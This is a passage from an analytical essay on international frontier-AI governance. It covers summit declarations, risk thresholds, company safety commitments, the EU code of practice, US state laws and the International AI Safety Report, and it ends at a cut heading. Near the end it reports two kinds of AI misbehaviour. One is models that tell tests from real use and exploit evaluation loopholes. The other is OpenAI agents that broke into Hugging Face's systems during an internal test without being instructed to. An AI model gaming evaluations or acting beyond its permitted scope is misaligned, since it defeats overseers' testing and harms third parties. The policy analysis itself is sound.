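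The American endorsement does not contradict Kratsios's speech, because the administration could sign the New Delhi text without changing its policy. The text includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty" and does not use the words "governance", "inclusive" or "diversity", although all three ideas run through the Paris statement. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, published by Brookings, another Washington think tank, calls the endorsement noteworthy because the Trump administration has left several multilateral organisations. It also points to the references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks.

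Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told the news agency AFP that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did little to protect the public. Her inference is reasonable but incomplete, because the number of governments taking part also affects what a text can contain. According to CSIS, the British hosts invited about 30 countries to Bletchley Park, while more than 100 took part in Paris, which made consensus much harder. A host who wants every government to sign will tend to remove whatever any of them objects to, so the long list of endorsers in New Delhi is weak evidence of agreement about risk.

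### What became of the threshold proposals

The Seoul ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds is the most specific promise about dangerous models in any of these texts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "threshold" to mean a point set in advance at which a developer has to take extra precautions. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the points at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" for governments to consider before the Paris summit, less than nine months later.

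The UK Government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made the agreement sound firmer than it was. It announced that nations had "signed up to developing proposals" over the coming months, but the agreed text describes this only as an ambition.

The ministers had described the dangerous abilities but had not said how much of each was too much. A model that helps a trained chemist find a research paper faster gives some assistance, as a library does. To set a threshold, somebody has to decide how much assistance is "meaningful" and how testers should measure it. The ministers also wanted to consider a model's safeguards, the setting in which people use it and how many people it reaches, so two models with the same abilities could pose different levels of risk.

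The OECD did much of the follow-up work. It ran a public consultation from 26 July to 10 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked whether thresholds should depend on computing power, what other kinds of threshold might work and what a developer should have to do after crossing one. The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's ability to help build a weapon, but is only an indirect sign of danger.

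Researchers also surveyed 166 experts. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Eunseo Dana Choi of the OECD presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November 2024 (OECD, 2025). In *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, urged governments in Paris to adopt interim thresholds before the science was complete and revise them as knowledge improved. It argued that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting.

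Governments were still discussing thresholds by the time of the Paris summit. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, an announcement of a panel on 7 February 2025, mentioned the Seoul ministers' ambition and called thresholds the subject of an "ongoing international conversation". UK AISI and the OECD brought experts together at the summit to discuss them, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. But the subject had little prominence there. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds, and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks took place in hotels away from the venue.

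The expert survey, published six months after the deadline as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), found growing interest in thresholds but concluded that it was still unclear which ones would be appropriate and how anyone should set them. The New Delhi declaration does not address thresholds. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published their own, so without a joint proposal, companies were deciding how much risk was acceptable.

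Strictly speaking, no government broke a promise when the thresholds were not delivered, because the ministers had only stated an ambition. But their other deliverable with the same deadline, the final version of the international scientific report on advanced AI, did appear about a week before the Paris summit. The report already had a chair, Yoshua Bengio, and a published interim version, while the ministers had named nobody to lead the work on thresholds. The report could also describe disagreements among experts and leave them open, whereas setting a threshold requires a decision that could delay a company's product.

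### Are declarations empty?

Kak dismissed the New Delhi declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that the official outcome did not include them. According to CSIS, his organisation had urged countries not to sign the Paris statement. Some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing international bodies.

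Declarations could even do harm, because a minister who has endorsed a text on trustworthy AI can tell voters that the government is acting, and may then feel less pressure to pass a law. This effect is hard to measure, but it is more likely when the text has no deadline and no named person in charge, since nobody can say when the government has failed.

Defenders reply that a declaration should be judged by its results. After Bletchley Park, the British government told Parliament about the scientific report and its new AI Safety Institute. Supporters can also cite the Network and the safety commitments companies made at Seoul. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, defended even the New Delhi commitments as "not completely inconsequential". He wanted governments to build on the voluntary agreements until they had binding ones, so his defence depends on whether they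 do.

An institution announced at a summit is not necessarily a result of the summit's declaration, so defenders of declarations sometimes credit them with too much. The UK and the US had both announced their safety institutes by the day governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They would probably have created them without it, although the summit gave them a reason to do it quickly. There is a better case for crediting declarations with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since it would have made little sense for any one government to create it alone.

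The test also gives different results for different summits. The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits led to work on dangerous models when the US and UK governments both wanted it. The Paris signatories launched their public-interest platform and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, which may be valuable but does not address severe risks. In New Delhi, governments recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. If testers outside the richest countries are using it by the time governments meet in Geneva in June 2027, the New Delhi text will have achieved more than its critics expected.

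## Company promises, codes of practice and laws

Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic set their own thresholds for dangerous models partly because they had promised governments that they would. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment, a public pledge that is not itself legally binding. A statutory duty is a requirement in a law, and a company that ignores it risks a penalty. A code of practice falls between the two, because signing is optional but helps companies show that they comply with a law that binds them anyway.

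A developer may do the same thing because of a promise, a code of practice or a law. For example, it may publish a safety framework, a document on how it will manage severe risks, because it promised to in Seoul, signed the EU's code or has to under Californian law. The reason matters most when the developer no longer wants to publish one.

### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The group was more international than the one at the Bletchley Park testing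 session and included companies from Canada, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. But Zhipu was still the only Chinese frontier company on the list in January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that four more organisations, including the chipmaker Nvidia, had joined by 7 February 2025.

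The companies promised to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them;
- explain what they will do if a model reaches a threshold;
- publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. This is much stronger than anything the governments agreed to in Seoul. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models without either breaking its commitment.

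The commitments also favour some governments over others. If details are too sensitive to publish, companies should share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments, which the text defines as those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. For most leading developers, that means the United States. A company may also share the details with the Australian government, but the commitments give Australia no claim to them.

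### What they delivered

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one. All twelve were among the 20 signatories. The other eight, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had not published one that METR counted.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development.

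These scores measure how far the companies are from the standards of older industries, which the Seoul text did not require them to meet. But companies that have not set pause thresholds fall short of the Seoul text itself, because they cannot keep their promise to stop without deciding when they would do so.

Companies had also been slow to keep an earlier promise. Four developers agreed at Bletchley Park to let the British institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, an article on the Seoul announcement, cites a Politico report that three had not done so by late April 2024. Companies have a better record on frameworks, possibly because a framework is easier to provide than access to an unreleased model.

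The Carnegie Endowment defended voluntary commitments as a way to set a minimum that companies could agree on, while accepting that they do not replace regulation. The twelve published frameworks give this view some support, because outsiders can compare them and lawmakers in the EU and California have since built on the idea.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. In it, the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to two news articles, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary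 pauses*.

The best argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If its rivals carry on, they build the dangerous models anyway, and the company that stopped loses its influence over how the industry builds them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes this as a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes companies to sacrifice safety for the next product.

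I would call Anthropic's new policy a departure from its Seoul promise, though that depends on how one reads the text. The signatories said that their approaches "may evolve" because the science was still developing, and that they would explain any changes in public. Anthropic did publish its new policy. But a competitor's progress is not a scientific finding about whether a model is dangerous, and the promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks has no exception for companies in a close race. Anthropic could avoid the contradiction by defining an intolerable risk as one that its rivals' models do not already pose.

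No one has the authority to decide whether companies have kept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments do not appoint a monitor or set penalties, and the British and South Korean governments only announced them.

If all the leading companies agreed to pause at the same threshold, they would no longer fear falling behind. Felstead lists this among the ways they could work together, but an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel restricting output. He argues that even unfounded fears of prosecution under competition law may discourage cooperation, and he wants the US government to issue guidance or create legal protections for safety work. A law could also remove the fear of falling behind by putting every company under the same duty.

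### New Delhi, Washington and the G7

Companies' promises since the Seoul summit commit them to less on dangerous models. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as signatories, along with the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

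They pledged to study how people use AI in practice and "generate evidence that supports policymaking" (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*). They also pledged to improve evaluations in different languages and cultural settings. The Indian minister had jobs in mind as one subject for the research on AI use (Outlook Business, *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*).

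Nolan overstated these pledges by calling them safety commitments. Testing in more languages could reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in Hindi, but neither pledge requires a company to set a threshold or hold back a model. They are more useful to a government that wants to know how AI is affecting its labour market.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is closer to the Seoul commitments in subject. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

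1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

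The outside auditor is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". But the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so a company can hire an undemanding auditor. None of the four layers includes a threshold or a promise to stop. None requires the company to publish the auditor's findings or gives the British, European, Canadian or Australian governments a way to see them.

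Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the Accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". But the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes much of the text.

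In October 2023 the G7's leaders endorsed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

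Participating companies all answer the same questions, so readers can compare them without already knowing them. The OECD does not grade the answers. Companies can also decline to take part, so governments learn most about those already willing to share information.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a stronger reason to keep their promises. In August 2025, the Commission confirmed that companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes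 a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The institute estimated that this chapter affects between five and 15 companies worldwide.

Ten of the code's twelve commitments are in the safety chapter. They address much the same topics as the Seoul commitments but leave less room for interpretation. A signatory must write a safety framework, identify and analyse its model's systemic risks, and proceed with development or release only if it finds those risks acceptable. It must also protect the model from theft and send the EU AI Office a report on the model. The chapter also covers serious incidents.

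The EU code's level of detail is clearest in its commitment on who is responsible for these risks inside a company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The people responsible also need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European version is specific enough for a regulator to check against an organisation chart and a budget, whereas in Seoul companies promised only to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources".

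Signing the EU's GPAI Code of Practice makes it easier for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission told signatories in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* that it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply with the Act by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

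The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Almost all the leading American developers signed, but none of the Chinese ones did. This is a better guide to the code's coverage of dangerous models than the total, because several of the 21 are small companies that probably do not train such models.

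Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. It had signed the Seoul commitments and would later sign the White House Accord, so it did not object to all safety promises. According to Bertuzzi, the Trump administration also criticised the code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it. That accusation overstates the pressure, since Meta did not sign and can still sell in Europe. But the Commission did make refusing inconvenient, which is how a code of practice gets companies to sign.

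Despite its new policy, Anthropic has still agreed, as a signatory of the code, to go ahead with a covered model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. It sets its own criteria for "acceptable", as it did under its old policy, but under the code the AI Office can ask to see the criteria and question them.

### What the five can legally require

**The European Union** has the widest powers. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever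 is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). RANE's *Brussels to Gain Enforcement Powers Over Most Capable AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, adds that the Commission can withdraw a model from the EU market.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which can alert it to documents it would not otherwise know to request.

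**The United States** has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the legal duties on frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report on its risks. They must also notify the state of critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

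Under the Californian law, a company can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, which makes its published promises close to legal duties. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A developer could therefore face a penalty for secretly ignoring a pledge to pause, but not for openly deleting the pledge, as Anthropic did.

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) blames differing state rules for "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department taskforce to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for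 One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) classes the framework as not yet enacted.

Political pressure has had more effect than these documents. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill did not pass the senate. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

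The administration's legal position is weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that an executive order, a proposed framework and a draft Federal Trade Commission policy statement are not statutes. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission, acting alone, can override a state law. The administration could still win in court, but by late November the taskforce had not obtained a ruling that settled the matter.

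Industry's main argument for a single federal law is the cost of following many state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said at a debate on 1 December that the burden could be heaviest for smaller businesses. This is a fair point about rules for chatbots or age checks, but it is less persuasive for frontier laws like California's, which largely spare small companies. As a compromise, Fiefia suggested that the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while the states keep their powers over matters such as fraud and children's safety.

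Congress may choose a different compromise. The FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed that it override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats won both houses in that month's elections, which improves her chances in Congress, but Trump could still veto the bill.

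At the federal level, companies can submit frontier models for a voluntary review under an executive order of 2 June 2026. The government had not published the rules for the review by 9 September, when a group of organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Other governments will find it hard to rely on the review while its rules are secret.

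**The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia** have no law that requires developers to test a frontier model or show it to the government. General laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, still apply to AI companies in all three countries. Developers can face penalties for misusing personal data or misleading customers, but these laws do not require anyone to check whether a model could help build a weapon.

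The British government has put off a general AI law. Canada's government proposed one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Australia's government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in September 2024, then left them out of its National AI Plan in December 2025. The parts of its planned national standard announced so far do not replace those safeguards.

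### What the Council of Europe's convention adds

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only treaty in this field that several of the five have signed. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day. Canada signed in February 2025. Australia helped negotiate the text but has not signed it, as far as the public record shows.

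None of the five had ratified the convention by the end of 2025, so it did not yet bind them. The US signed it under the Biden administration, and Trump's officials seem unlikely to ratify a treaty on AI after firmly rejecting global governance of it.

The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI. For private companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules directly or address the risks in some other way. The convention also requires measures to assess and reduce risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

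For frontier models, the convention adds a general duty to manage risk but sets no threshold, gives no right of access and creates no international inspector. It may be most useful to people treated unfairly through the use of an AI system, because governments that ratify it must give them ways to complain. The EU's AI Act already covers most of what the convention requires. Ratification by Canada or the UK would change more, because neither has a general AI law and each would have to show how it meets the same requirements.

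### One new model in all five places

Suppose a large American company releases a new model worldwide on 7 December 2026. The model generates text and images, and its training took more than 10^26 operations. The company has signed the Seoul commitments, the EU's code and the White House Accord.

| Place | Legal duties specific to frontier models | Government testing before release |
|---|---|---|
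| European Union | Notify the Commission; document the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The company must evaluate the model itself; the Commission can demand access |
| United States | Under Californian law, publish a framework and a report on the model, and report critical incidents; no federal equivalent | By agreement with US CAISI |
| United Kingdom | None | By agreement with UK AISI |
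| Canada | None | By agreement with the Canadian institute |
| Australia | None | By agreement with the Australian institute |

In the EU, the company must also publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. It does not need a licence from the Commission to release the model, but the Commission can question it afterwards and may fine it or order it to change the model.

The company must also mark the model's images in a form that software can detect. Providers with older products had until 2 December to comply, but a model released on 7 December gets no extra time, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A second voluntary code helps companies meet this duty. Companies that do not follow it must show that their own methods are good enough, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The European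 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that more than 180 organisations have signed the code.

Since 2 December the EU has also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that a general image generator can fall under the ban even if its maker never intended such uses, when the output is reasonably foreseeable and the safeguards do not reliably prevent it. The company therefore needs evidence that its filters work, and a line in its terms of use forbidding such images would probably not be enough. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

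If a customer then uses the model to build a tool for screening job applicants, that tool counts as high-risk in the EU. The duties on the model itself apply now, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk tools of this kind until 2 December 2027.

People in Canada, Australia and the UK benefit from some of these rules. California requires companies to publish a framework and a report, so an official in Canberra can read both on the day they are released. Companies also send a fuller report to the EU AI Office, but it is confidential and the official has no right to see it.

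The company could also avoid most of these duties by withholding the model from the EU. It would still have to publish its documents in California. In the other three countries, its only obligations specific to frontier risk would be the promises it had made in Seoul, which it could rewrite.

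## The International AI Safety Report as shared evidence

The five governments have very different laws on frontier models, but they may still be able to agree on what researchers know about the models. The International AI Safety Report is meant to collect that knowledge. It regularly reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people can manage them. An official who wants a new law and one who opposes it can both accept that criminals use AI to find weaknesses in software, and then argue about the remedy. The report recommends no policies, which makes it harder for a government to dismiss the evidence because it dislikes the advice.

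### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

On 2 November 2023, the day after their declaration, the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support the report, and the British government chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the report would summarise the best existing research rather than present new research, and would come out before the next summit.

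| Date | Publication | Contents | Summit it preceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Capabilities, risks and safeguards, by 75 experts | Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full report | The same subjects in more depth, by 96 experts | Paris |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they mean for risk | None |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Safeguards and risk management | None |
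| February 2026 | Second full report | Risks from the most capable models, by over 100 experts | New Delhi |

The team added the two Key Updates because a yearly report was too slow. They finished the first full report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) had to add a note to the *International AI Safety Report* warning that AI had gained abilities since his team assessed the risks. He and many other experts had until recently thought one of the results, on a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could keep up.

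### Who decides what goes in

The rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the chair, Bengio, appoint the writers and senior advisers and decide the scope and final wording. Governments choose only the members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The 2026 team describes much the same arrangement.

The panel includes both scientists and officials. For the first full report, Australia nominated Bronwyn Fox of the University of New South Wales, and Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer. The EU nominated Juha Heikkilä of its AI Office, and the United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce.

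If the panel cannot agree, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), included a section called "Differing views", but neither full report has a section with that name. The writers also describe disputes in the main text. In 2024, for example, they wrote that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. These passages show how much the experts disagree, but usually not who holds which view.

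The British government is more involved in the report than any other government. It commissioned the report, and staff from UK AISI run the secretariat with Bengio's institute, Mila. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) denies that any government or company influenced the content. The rules support this, since no official can order Bengio to change a sentence. But they also give a great deal of power to Bengio, who picks his own writers and signed both of the public warnings about AI in 2023. He has used that power to include some well-known sceptics of catastrophic risk, such as Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University.

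*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first full report for listing risks without explaining how they were chosen or whether the list was complete. The 2026 team adopted a clearer rule, covering only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the change to "extensive consultation", which does not tell readers whose concerns were set aside.

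### What the 2026 report found

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that AI was improving quickly but unevenly. Leading systems could answer International Mathematical Olympiad questions at gold-medal standard, yet still struggled to count the objects in a picture. The main findings on risk and its management were:

- Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
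- Criminals and attackers with links to states were using AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.
- Models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.
- AI had not affected overall employment, but demand for early-career workers seemed to be falling in some exposed occupations, such as writing.
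- Most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices compulsory.

The finding about tests matters most for coordination between governments. Pre-deployment testing is useful only if a model behaves in a test roughly as it will after release. If it behaves differently, a country that relies on a partner's results repeats the partner's mistake.

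The International AI Safety Report concluded that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), instead mentions tasks that take several hours. Both can be true because an agent may occasionally finish a long task that it usually fails.

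The report covers evidence up to December 2025, and at least one of its findings is now out of date. The report found that AI was not yet carrying out cyberattacks fully autonomously, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

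The same attack casts doubt on a second statement, that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues defined this as a situation in which nobody controls an AI system and there is no clear way to regain control. The July attack did not meet that definition, because people eventually stopped it. But Bengio said in September that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The February statement may still be correct under that definition, but a government would be unwise to take much comfort from it.

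### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice that governments face the "evidence dilemma". One can set out the argument in three premises:

1. AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers can gather evidence about the risks.
2. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt a measure that is useless or harmful, and that becomes hard to remove.
3. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

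If all three are true, no choice of timing is free of risk.

The o3 case supports the first premise, but the premise fits some risks better than others. Researchers already have robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while much of what they know about future systems comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Companies are also partly responsible for the shortage of evidence, because they have commercial reasons to withhold information. Governments can shorten the delay by requiring developers to share what they know, as the EU AI Office now has the power to do.

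Whether the second premise holds depends on the measure. A duty to publish a safety framework imposes little burden, and a legislature can repeal it. Technical rules can go out of date more quickly. The EU's presumption of systemic risk, for example, depends on the computing power used to train a model. But some recent progress has come from using more computing power when models answer questions, so a regulator who looked only at training could miss a dangerous model.

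The third premise is most convincing when nobody can undo the harm, as when a developer has published a dangerous model's weights. It is weaker for gradual changes such as the effect on jobs, because a government can watch employment figures and may still have time to respond. Some feared harms may also never happen, in which case a government that waited would have lost nothing.

The dilemma is real for some risks, but acting too early and acting too late are not always equally bad. The case for acting early is strongest when the harm would be permanent and the measure is easy to reverse. Testing and incident reporting are especially suited to early action because they also produce the missing evidence. Governments could also decide in advance which findings would make them act, but they have so far failed to agree on the thresholds this would require.

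### Two other scientific panels

The UK government said that initiatives such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the principles behind the AI report. In the IPCC's best-known procedure, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but they do not approve any part of the AI report.

Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to disown the findings later, because its own delegates accepted every sentence. It also takes time and lets delegates hold out for weaker wording. Delay would be a particular problem for AI, since the first full report needed a correction less than two months after the writers finished. Skipping this approval is faster, but it lets a government ignore the result without contradicting anything it has agreed to.

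An Oxford proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), suggested a compromise for a new United Nations scientific panel. An advisory council could change the wording by a two-thirds majority. The council would aim to approve the final text by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough, so a single objector could not block publication.

The UN set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members and must report every year, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first publication, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, has a much wider scope than the International AI Safety Report, covering education, agriculture, human rights and culture as well. The next report is due in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

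According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel has its own version of the evidence dilemma, warning that governments may get conclusive evidence only when it is too late to use it. Its argument is more one-sided than the one Bengio's other team made in February, because it leaves out the danger of adopting a bad rule too early.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report partly to complement the UN panel's work, but the two already overlap. The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack dealt with loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report also covers. Bengio leads both, so they are unlikely to contradict each other on the main points. That makes the message more consistent, but it also makes the UN panel a weaker check on the report than it would be under a different chair.

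### The United States withdraws its support

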